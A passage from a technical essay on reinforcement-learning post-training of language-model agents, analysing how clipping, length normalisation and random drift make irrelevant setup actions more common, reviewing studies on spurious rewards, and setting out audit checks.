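αβ · q(1 − q) · (θ − θ₀)

The drift levels off because the pull toward the start grows with distance and the random pushes don't. For small steps and advantages with a mean square of 1, the drift's standard deviation approaches √(α / (2βN)). With a step size α of 1, N = 512 attempts and β = 0.1, this is about 0.10 logits, so an action that started at 10% usually stays between roughly 9% and 11%.

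The same penalty also limits how much more likely useful actions become. On a task the agent passes half the time, an action with true effect δ settles about 2δ/β logits above its starting point. The needed key file rises by 3.3 logits, which takes its probability from 10% to about 75%. An action that raises the pass rate by one percentage point would go from 10% to only 12%.

Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can't stop a policy from concentrating on a single strategy if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough compared with the penalty's weight, β. An incidental choice has no reward gap, so the theorem doesn't show that the penalty fails against drift. Their experiments are more worrying, because accuracy on competition maths problems eventually collapsed under GRPO in both Qwen and Phi models, even with a KL penalty.

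### Early luck and superstition

The variance formula does not distinguish updates that make an action more likely from those that make it less likely, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that two baselines with the same variance can lead to different behaviour. Their simplest test was a choice among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever the agent happens to try first, and some of the fifteen runs settled on the action worth 0.7. With a high baseline, trying an action usually makes it less likely, and every run settled on the best action.

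Another experiment used two actions worth 1 and 0, a baseline of −1, and the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps when the policy is nearly certain. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended on the worthless action, from the smallest step size to the largest. With the ordinary gradient, the policy provably converges to the better action eventually, although it can stay stuck for a long time. If early luck can make a policy settle on a worse action, it should more easily make it settle on one of two equal actions, since no later signal favours the other.

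Group-relative methods mostly avoid low baselines at the first turn, but the group mean can be far too low for an agent that has reached a strong position by turn 30. When that happens, nearly every action the agent takes from that position gets a positive advantage.

Jordan and colleagues found similar early commitment in an agent trained in a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They tried 800 randomly chosen step sizes. When the step size was above the best value, the policy often became nearly deterministic too soon and stayed stuck in poor behaviour. The problem persisted when they rescaled the gradients, and also appeared under PPO, a method that limits the size of each policy change.

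Game developers have also had this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a three-a-side skating game in which the whole team received the same reward, so an agent could get credit for a goal it had not contributed to. The developers increased the batch size to prevent what they called superstition, and they blocked actions that were impossible at a given moment. Before they blocked those actions, training was unstable, and agents that faced penalties eventually stopped acting at all. The paper reports no comparison between batch sizes, so its evidence is practical experience rather than measurement, but it agrees with the formula.

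The word "superstition" goes back to an experiment B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of the birds developed odd routines, such as turning in circles. He proposed that food had happened to follow a movement, which made the bird repeat the movement more often, and so made it more likely to come just before the next delivery. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment, observed the birds more closely, and found that most tended to peck as the food became due. Accidental reinforcement should give different birds different habits, so a shared habit suggests another cause.

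### Do runs with different seeds diverge?

Developers can apply the same test to language models by repeating a training run with a different random seed. A habit that affects reward should usually shift in the same direction in each run, while an irrelevant one should drift in different directions.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how models' written reasoning becomes strange to human readers. They use "language drift" for any departure from human language, whether or not chance caused it. They prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Under supervised fine-tuning, the drift has a fixed limit because the model imitates a fixed set of texts. The theorem is about what the reward permits, and they are clear that reinforcement learning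 doesn't cause the drift by itself.

Any cap on language drift also provably lowers the highest reward a model could reach, but the proof doesn't show that good performance requires strange wording. The drift measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that writes ordinary English can still move very far from the human distribution by becoming almost certain of the right answers.

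The experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on grade-school maths, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds for each method, 30 runs in all. To test whether the seeds had diverged, the experimenters showed parts of one run's reasoning to the other four runs of the same kind and asked them to guess its answer. For Llama and Gemma, the sibling runs found reasoning from reinforcement learning harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training. The differences on the summary score were −0.17 and −0.09, and the gap remained between checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, the difference was +0.56, in the opposite direction. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, so the improvement required little new behaviour.

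The Llama and Gemma results are consistent with accumulated chance, but they don't establish it. The supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions, which made them easier for each other to follow. The reinforcement-learning runs may also have found different useful ways to reason, in which case some of the differences in wording had a real effect. A cleaner test would plant an action known to be irrelevant and track how often it appears across seeds.

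In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, with 64 attempts per update and 600 updates. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced hyphenated word salad. These results are harder to interpret because the rewards came from the model's own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, and Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. Once a run's ratings began to favour some style, that style earned higher rewards, so a small accidental difference could become a real incentive. A fixed test suite removes this feedback but not the sampling noise that started it.

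## Checking whether clipped updates favour some irrelevant actions

An irrelevant action has zero expected credit if the policy being trained is the one that produced the attempts. Usually the two differ, because developers run several updates on each batch and each update changes the policy. GRPO handles this mismatch with a rule called clipping, which can make an irrelevant action consistently more likely or consistently less likely.

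### The probability ratio and the clip

Generating attempts is slow, especially for an agent that runs dozens of commands in each one. Developers therefore collect a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model on each in turn. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,024 answers at a time, 16 to each of 64 maths questions, and used 128 answers per update, so each batch gave eight updates.

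Only the first of the eight uses answers from the current policy. To correct for this, training multiplies each token's advantage A by the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

π_old is the policy that generated the attempt, and π_new is the current one. If the current policy is 1.3 times as likely to open the key file, each recorded opening gets a weight of 1.3. With this correction alone, the expected push on an irrelevant action from a fresh mini-batch is still zero.

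Large ratios make training unstable, so PPO limits their influence, and GRPO took over the same rule. With a clip of 0.2, the objective for each token is

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) is the number between 0.8 and 1.2 that lies closest to ρ. If A is positive and ρ is already above 1.2, the expression is constant, so the token stops pushing its own probability up. If A is negative and ρ is below 0.8, the token stops pushing its probability down. Pushes back towards the old probability still count in full.

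Suppose the advantages are random. While ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the positive and negative pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the negative ones remain, and below 0.8 only the positive ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same result for a single decision, where the expected gradient is zero inside the interval and can point back towards it from outside.

### A rare action and a common one

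Suppose opening the key file is irrelevant and the agent passes half its attempts. A pass then has an advantage of +1 and a failure has −1. Earlier updates on this batch have, by chance, moved the logit for opening the file by 0.24, and were equally likely to move it up or down.

If the agent opened the file 10% of the time when it generated the batch, the clipping limits are 8% and 12%. A move up takes the probability to 12.4%, above the upper limit, so attempts that opened the file and passed no longer contribute to the update, while attempts that opened it and failed still push the probability down. A move down takes the probability to 8.04%, just inside the lower limit, so the upward and downward pushes still cancel.

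If the agent opened the file 80% of the time, the limits for opening it are 64% and 96%. But leaving the file closed is also an action, with a probability of 20% and limits of 16% and 24%. The agent reaches these narrower limits first, when the probability of opening is 84% or 76%. A move up takes the probability of opening to 83.6%, which is inside the limit, and a move down takes it to 75.9%, which is outside.

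| Original chance of opening | Expected push after a move up | Expected push after a move down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.054 | 0 | −0.027 |
| 80% | 0 | +0.092 | +0.046 |

The clip makes the rare action rarer and the common one more common, although neither action affects the outcome. This happens because the upper and lower clipping limits are equally far away in probability but not in logits. From 10%, the upper limit is 0.20 logits away and the lower one 0.25. From 80%, the upper limit is 0.27 away and the lower one 0.23. At 50% the two distances are equal, so active clipping causes no bias. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) makes the general point that active clipping need not produce any overall bias.

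The move of 0.24 logits is large for a single batch and was chosen to make the asymmetry visible. *Rate or Fate?* shows that when steps are small compared with the clip threshold, clipping doesn't, to a first approximation, change the average direction of training. Whether the bias matters in a real run therefore has to be measured.

### Training on random rewards

One way to measure this bias is to replace the rewards with coin tosses. No action can then affect the reward, so every action is irrelevant and the true gradient is zero. A single run can still drift by chance, but if a habit changes in the same direction across many runs, the training procedure must be the cause.

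Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in maths, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct scoring. If most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised answers were right too, so that wouldn't explain the gain.

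Training on random rewards also raised the share of answers in which the model wrote Python code from 65% to as much as 95.6%, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right about 61% of the time, far more often than answers without it. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin by saying it would use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4%. So training made an already common habit more common even though the rewards did not favour it, and the habit happened to be useful on the test.

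They attributed the effect to clipping, and gave the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. To test this explanation, they removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the mini-batch to cover the whole batch, and shrank the batch to the size of one mini-batch. The last two leave one update per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies. None of the three reliably reproduced the gain or the increase in code. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

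The two batch-size controls are weaker evidence than they appear, because those runs made an eighth as many updates, so the policy had less opportunity to change. Runs with clipping disabled in the code made the full number of updates, but their results varied greatly between seeds, and some also reached high accuracy.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training methods on random rewards, again with a Qwen2.5 maths model. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, don't clip. REBEL fits changes in the log-probabilities of two answers to the difference in their rewards. Under both methods, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only when the rewards were correct. Under PPO and GRPO, which do clip, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, but it rose with one GRPO seed and fell with another. This is evidence that the clipped methods were less stable, but it doesn't show a consistent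 bias.

Their simpler experiment bears more directly on early actions. They trained each method on a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. The arithmetic above predicts a bias in this direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but that can't favour either action if both have the same reward distribution, so clipping is the likelier cause.

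### Did the model remember the answers?

The gains depend heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

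Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic. It improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues also traced part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 to formatting. The base model does worse when its prompt uses a chat template, and training mostly restored the accuracy it had without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by locating a circuit in the model that is involved in retrieving memorized answers.

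Memorization can explain why accuracy rises when a model becomes more committed to its usual answers, but not why random rewards would make it more committed. An auditor who wants to know why a habit spread mainly needs to know what caused that commitment, and contaminated test problems are no reason to dismiss the change in behaviour.

Memorized test answers are also unlikely to explain the results of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), who used synthetic arithmetic problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they found that random rewards can produce large improvements on new problems, but not reliably. They trained successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on random rewards. Starting from one checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, eight runs gained 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four runs, which finished between 59% and 77.5%. But across twelve checkpoints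 from the same stage of the model's development, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

### The case against the clipping explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the Qwen experiment with settings close to the original ones and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also proved that, with their training settings, the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

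The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. The bound compares absolute sizes, but under random rewards the ordinary part of the update averages zero, however large it is, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If every clipping correction pointed the same way, corrections a seventeenth the size of this noise would match its accumulated total after 17², or about 290, updates. A small bias can therefore matter in a long run. The unclipped runs that improved are a harder objection to answer, because they show that accuracy can rise without clipping. Shao and colleagues had also seen some unclipped runs improve.

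Chen and colleagues found that with clipping, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options, fell steadily during training, while without clipping it could rise. They also derive that, in a choice between two actions without clipping, random rewards tend to lower entropy when the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and to raise it when the probability is higher. They agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping concentrates the model on what it already tends to do, but disagree with them about whether this is what improves its maths.

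The paper's explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. A distilled Llama model that started at 65.6% did improve, and a weaker Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved less. But the paper's formula supports only part of this explanation. For a group of G answers of which n are correct, the expected loss from random scoring is n(G − n)/G. This equals the entire signal that correct scoring would have provided, so on average random scoring doesn't push the model towards correct answers. The formula can explain why training is smoother when most answers are correct, but a rise in accuracy needs some other cause.

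Mao and colleagues tested this explanation by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of answers. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both models, so something about the starting model must also affect how it responds to the training.

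Another experiment used random tokens in place of the questions. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random. The effect of an uninformative reward thus depends on which behaviour the prompt brings out, so results from maths questions are weak evidence of what an agent will do at its second command.

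The evidence that clipping favours likely actions is stronger than the evidence that it raises test scores. The evidence for this bias comes from the arithmetic, the two-action experiment, and measurements of token probability and entropy by two groups that otherwise disagree. The size of the bias for an agent's setup actions is unknown because these experiments trained models on single answers and didn't track early commands.

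### Running the check on an agent

An auditor can check whether clipped updates favour some irrelevant actions in a particular agent by training it on shuffled rewards. The agent attempts its tasks and the test suite scores the attempts as usual. Before computing advantages, the auditor randomly reassigns the scores among the attempts in each group. If two of eight attempts passed, two attempts chosen at random get a 1. Assigning rewards by coin toss would also make them uninformative, but shuffling keeps the real mix of easy and hard tasks, and so the real sizes of the advantages.

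1. Start from the checkpoint that the real training started from, with the same prompts, group size, mini-batches, clip, optimizer and penalties.
2. Choose the early actions to track before looking at any results, and measure how often the starting model takes each one.
3. Train on shuffled rewards for about 100 updates, and repeat with ten random seeds. The run should be short because actions that become rare by chance tend to stay rare.
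4. Measure the same actions again. For each one, average the change in its logit over the seeds and compare the average with the spread between seeds.
5. Repeat the test with new seeds for any action that seems to move consistently, since an auditor who tracks many actions will find a few by luck.

The measurements in steps 2 and 4 take little compute because the agent runs for only its first few turns. The starting model needs the most careful measurement because every seed is compared with the same starting figure, so an error in that figure would look like a shift in the same direction in every run. With 2,000 attempts, the estimate for an action taken 10% of the time is typically off by about 0.075 logits.

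The rise from 10% to 25% in the earlier example is 1.1 logits. If a steady bias caused all of it over 1,000 updates, 100 updates should produce a shift of about 0.11 logits. With 512 attempts per update and the idealized step size used earlier, chance drift over 100 updates is about 0.13 logits, so a single run can't reveal the bias. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.042 logits, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.11. Even then, the auditor should expect only about eight of the ten runs to move up and shouldn't require all of them to.

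If an action's probability shifts consistently, the next step is to repeat the runs with one update per batch. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1, so clipping has no effect, provided the software computes both probabilities identically. The total number of updates has to match the first set of runs, which means generating more attempts. If the shift disappears, reusing the batch caused it, most likely through the clip. If it remains, the cause is something else, such as how the loss averages over attempts of different lengths.

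If the action became more common in real training but not under shuffled rewards, the increase depended on the real rewards. The action may have helped the agent succeed, or it may have accompanied something that did. Shuffling can't separate the two because it removes the reward for both. Clipping could still have contributed to the increase, because real rewards push useful actions the same way at every update, so the policy can move further within a batch and reach the clip more often than it does under random rewards. The auditor should therefore record the share of clipped tokens at the early turns in both kinds of run. If the share is much higher in real training, the shuffled runs probably understate the bias.

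## Choosing how to average over tokens and episode lengths

An update combines the pushes on every token the agent wrote, across attempts whose lengths may differ severalfold. The REINFORCE formula adds the pushes up, but most training code also divides by some measure of length. If a setup action changes how long attempts run, this division can make the action more or less common even when the action has no effect on success.

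### Four ways to combine the tokens

Let ℓ be a token's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. A batch contains G attempts, and the agent writes Lᵢ tokens in attempt i, not counting the output of its commands.

The original GRPO averages within each attempt first, then over attempts (the episode mean):

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for long reasoning, averages over all the tokens together (the token mean):

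(1 / Σⱼ Lⱼ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed, divides by a constant M, such as the maximum length:

(1 / (G·M)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

For agents, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages within each turn, then over the Kᵢ turns of an attempt, then over attempts (the turn mean):

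(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ (1/Lᵢₖ) Σₜ ℓᵢₖₜ

The table shows the total weight each rule gives a 40-token setup action, leaving out the factor 1/G. It assumes that half the attempts in the batch have 2,000 tokens and half have 8,000, M is 8,000, turns average 200 tokens, and the setup action takes up a whole turn.

| Rule | In a 2,000-token attempt | In an 8,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Episode mean | 40/2,000 = 0.02 | 40/8,000 = 0.005 |
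| Token mean | 40/5,000 = 0.008 | 40/5,000 = 0.008 |
| Constant divisor | 40/8,000 = 0.005 | 40/8,000 = 0.005 |
| Turn mean | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/40 = 0.025 |

A developer can offset differences between rows by changing the learning rate. Differences within a row are more serious because they make the same action count more in a short attempt than in a long one. The turn mean also gives a 40-token command as much weight as a 400-token turn. If the agent wrote 160 tokens of reasoning before the command in the same turn, the command's weights would fall to 0.02 and 0.005, the same as under the episode mean.

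### A useless action that stretches failures

Suppose an agent passes half its attempts whether or not it takes a certain setup action. A pass has an advantage of +1 and a failure has −1. Without the action, every attempt takes 2,000 tokens. With it, passes still take 2,000 tokens but failures take 8,000. Installing an extra tool might lengthen failures like this by giving a stuck agent more to try before it gives up.

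Under the episode mean, the expected credit per token of the action is

0.5/2,000 − 0.5/8,000 = 0.00019

Skipping the action gets 0.5/2,000 − 0.5/2,000 = 0, so training makes the useless action more common. With a constant divisor M, taking the action also gets 0.5/M − 0.5/M = 0, so training favours neither choice.

The earlier proof that an incidental action gets zero expected credit assumed that the multiplier depends only on the scores. Dividing by the episode length L changes the multiplier from A to A/L, and the action affects L. Training then reinforces whatever raises the average of A/L, which may not raise the pass rate.

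In this example, the bias gives the action as much credit as it would earn by raising the pass rate from 50% to about 69% while leaving every attempt at 2,000 tokens. The episode mean would even reinforce a harmful action that cut the pass rate to 25% but stretched failures to 8,000 tokens. If the action were rare enough to leave the advantages at +1 and −1, its credit would be 0.25/2,000 − 0.75/8,000, or about +0.00003.

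The sign reverses if the action lengthens successful attempts instead. Its expected credit is then 0.5/8,000 − 0.5/2,000, or about −0.00019, so training makes the action rarer although it does no harm. A setup action that made successful attempts four times as long would have to raise the pass rate above 80% to earn any positive credit. If the action lengthens successful and failed attempts equally, the two terms cancel.

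The turn mean has the same bias when the action adds turns. With 10 turns in a pass and 40 in a failure, the setup turn gets 0.5/10 − 0.5/40, or +0.0375. The bias disappears if the action only makes later turns wordier, because the number of turns stays the same.

The token mean is nearly neutral because all attempts share one divisor. Lengthening a failed attempt raises that divisor a little, which slightly weakens the attempt's penalty. If no other attempt takes the action, about a fifth of the episode-mean bias remains when averaging over a group of 16 attempts, and less than 1% when averaging over a batch of 512.

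### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO reported

Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO's division by length caused part of the growth in the length of reasoning models' answers, which many researchers in early 2025 took as a sign of deeper thought. The division makes the penalty on each token smaller in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly.

In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition maths, answers got longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, with similar accuracy.

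The experiment can't show that the length division was responsible, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation lengthened answers on an arithmetic game. Training on only the negative advantages reproduced the lengthening, but training on only the positive ones didn't. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

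*DAPO* similarly argues that the episode mean barely penalises gibberish and repetition in very long answers, and gives little weight to each step of good long reasoning. Switching to the token mean raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 maths exam from 41% to 42%. This was the smallest gain of the recipe's five changes, which together raised the score from 30% to 50%. The paper justifies the token mean more by stability, since length and entropy grew unhealthily without it.

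*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite effect on length, with the token mean consistently producing longer answers than GRPO, though not necessarily more accurate ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why results might differ. The episode mean favors short correct answers and penalizes long wrong ones only weakly. The first effect dominates when a model is usually right, and the second when it is usually wrong. The paper considers this length bias minor in GRPO and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers at once. But these experiments used single answers, whose lengths may depend less on an early choice than the lengths of agent episodes do.

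### The case for dividing by length

Longer attempts produce noisier gradients. *VL Norm* (He, Luo et al., 2025) generated 128 answers to one maths question and measured how far each answer's summed gradient lay from the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

In a batch split evenly between attempts of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the long attempts would therefore supply 80% of the noise variance under a constant divisor but only 20% under the episode mean. By the paper's formulas, the noise relative to the size of the update is 1.25 times as large with the constant divisor as with the episode mean. About 56% more attempts would offset this extra noise, but more attempts would not remove the episode mean's bias towards an action that makes failed attempts longer.

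Some of this noise affects a setup action only indirectly. With a constant divisor, the action's own 40 tokens get the same weight however long the attempt runs. The extra noise comes from the thousands of later tokens, whose gradients update parameters that also determine the action's probability.

He and colleagues propose weighting each attempt by 1/L and rescaling the weights to a constant sum. They call the result unbiased, but their proof assumes that the expected gradient is the same at every length. That isn't true in the example above, where an attempt that took the action and ran to 8,000 tokens must have failed. Their rule would give such a failure a quarter of the weight of a short attempt, so most of the bias would remain. Reducing the noise still seems to help. On the arithmetic game CountDown, DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 375 updates with the rule and after 1,000 without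 it.

The token mean can also make training less stable. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the episode mean using two models and two sets of maths problems. The token mean reached a higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but its final accuracy was 0.8 to 2.7 points lower in three of the four. It did better when answer lengths varied widely, and worse when wrong and right answers differed greatly in average length.

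Their own rule averages over the tokens of successful and failed answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons. In large groups, it should also be neutral towards the action that stretches failures, because every failing token in a group gets the same weight. But with only eight failures in a group, one stretched failure raises the average failure length from 2,000 to 2,750 tokens, which leaves about 36% of the episode-mean bias.

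### Comparisons on agents with many turns

Failed attempts often run until the turn limit. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One attempt succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, while another by the same model at the same task failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. Under a token mean, the failed attempt has 79.5% of the combined weight.

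Some agent software also counts the final score once per turn when it computes the baseline. This makes the baseline for this pair 14/64, or 0.22, instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues changed the baseline and the averaging rule separately in GRPO training of Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at the end of training.

| Baseline counts each | Averaging rule | 1.5B model | 3B model | 3B model, mean of two further runs |
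|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Token mean | 73.4 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Episode | Token mean | 38.3 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Turn | Episode mean | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| Episode | Episode mean | 82.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

Correcting only the baseline made results worse, probably because the two distortions had been offsetting each other. With a baseline of 0.22, the success gets an advantage of +0.78 and the failure gets −0.22 before scaling, so the failure's extra tokens roughly balance its smaller advantage. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are equal in size, so the downward push from the failure's tokens has 3.9 times the total weight of the upward push from the success's tokens. Averaging over tokens within each episode removes this imbalance.

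On WebShop, a simulated online store where successful and failed episodes are closer in length, using both changes raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%. These experiments support the episode mean over the token mean when failures run much longer than successes, but they didn't include a constant divisor or track any early action.

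Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a constant divisor in *AsyncWebRL*, on agents that browse real websites. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. The standard loss divided each attempt's contribution by its number of steps, so a token in a successful attempt had about 2.4 times as much weight as one in a failed attempt. Their agent sees only one earlier screenshot and its own previous response, so it has to copy its notes forward at each step. Under the standard loss, these notes became wordy and responses grew to about 240 tokens.

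Dividing by a constant 10 instead left test success almost unchanged, while attempts took fewer steps and used fewer tokens per step. This held for two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting. Of the evidence from real agents, this result is the closest to the stretched-failure example. The growth in notes depended on the averaging rule, and the added words apparently didn't improve success.

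Failed tool calls can lengthen attempts too. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved maths problems by writing code. Its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The Qwen model kept using tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. It tended to retry after a failed call, and retries were more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer.

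The paper adds up the advantages on all tool-call tokens and finds that weighting attempts by length turned this total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. It interprets the negative total as suppression of tool use. But a negative total doesn't by itself mean that training favours other actions over tool calls. An agent that retries after an error is already in a poor position, and a penalty shared by every choice in that position cancels out, as the shared reward for a careful start did in the key-file example. The total could still matter in a neural network, since penalising many retries may also affect similar calls. The paper's remedy raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 3.6 points, but the remedy combines three changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

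A constant divisor is the safest choice for investigating why a setup action spread, and a token mean over a large batch is nearly as safe. The episode mean is easier to defend when stable training is the priority and a few very long failures would otherwise dominate. The turn mean makes sense if short commands would otherwise count for little beside long reasoning, but it requires the same caution when an action changes the number of turns.

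### Signs in the training log

An auditor first has to find out which averaging rule the code applied, because it can differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by answer length, although the PPO objective doesn't. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a mean within each turn in its main formula, but its appendix says that the smaller ALFWorld model used a token mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that most people don't know they are making this choice, since it can come down to one line of code.

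Splitting a batch to fit it into memory can also change the averaging rule. If the software computes a separate token mean for each piece and each piece holds only one attempt, the result is an episode mean.

Several measurements then help show whether length is distorting credit:

- The lengths of passed and failed attempts at the same task. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks a normalized version of this gap during training. In one small Qwen model trained with the episode mean, wrong answers were much longer than right ones.
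- The lengths of passes and failures with and without each setup action. The warning sign is an action that leaves the pass rate alone, goes with longer failures, and keeps spreading.
- The length of failures, or the number of tokens per turn, after the pass rate has levelled off. Continued growth suggests that something other than success is driving it.
- The share of the total weight that falls on failed attempts. A sharp rise under a token mean or constant divisor shows that long failures are coming to dominate the updates.

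These comparisons should use a fixed set of tasks. As an agent masters the easy tasks, its remaining failures come from harder ones, which may take longer under any averaging rule.

The most direct check needs no new training. The auditor takes saved attempts that faced the same choice, averages A/L over those that took the action, and subtracts the average over those that didn't. The auditor then repeats this with A divided by a constant. If the first difference is clearly positive and the second is near zero or negative, the length division is making the action more common. Training on shuffled rewards can miss this problem, because shuffling breaks the link between failing and running long. A better follow-up is a short training run with the real rewards and a constant divisor, with the learning rate adjusted to keep the average update the same size.

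## Finding habits that spread because they accompany good actions

An irrelevant action can become much more common if it tends to accompany something useful, even when the loss has no clipping or length division and the batches are large enough to make drift negligible. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, where a trait is any property of a model's output or internal activity that an observer can score. They compare it to what happened with the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

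Their other comparison, with the long tails of male widowbirds, fits less well because the long tail itself helped males mate. In the experiment they cite, the researcher glued extra feathers onto some males' tails, and those males mated more.

### A useful survey that brings the key file along

The thorough version of the key-file example follows the same pattern as the fox example, shown here with rounder numbers. In 20% of attempts, the agent decides at its first turn to survey the whole project, which raises its chance of passing from 40% to 60%. In half of these attempts, and in no others, it also opens the key file at turn 2. Opening the file does not affect the outcome.

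The agent then opens the file in 10% of attempts and passes 60% of those. Only one in nine of the remaining attempts began with a survey, so the agent passes 42% of them. To an auditor who compares the two pass rates, opening the file appears to raise the pass rate by 18 points, even though it has no effect.

Surveying has a true effect of 20 points, so the expected push on its logit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032. The expected push on opening the file after a survey is zero, because the agent passes 60% of the time whether or not it opens the file. If training raises surveying from 20% to 80%, which takes about 65 updates with the idealized step size of 1 used earlier, the agent still opens the file after half of its surveys. The share of attempts that open it therefore rises from 10% to 40%. This rise would appear in nearly every run, so repeating the run with different random seeds can't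 distinguish this habit from a useful one. Perfectly accurate credit wouldn't prevent the rise either, because the expected credit for opening the file is already correct.

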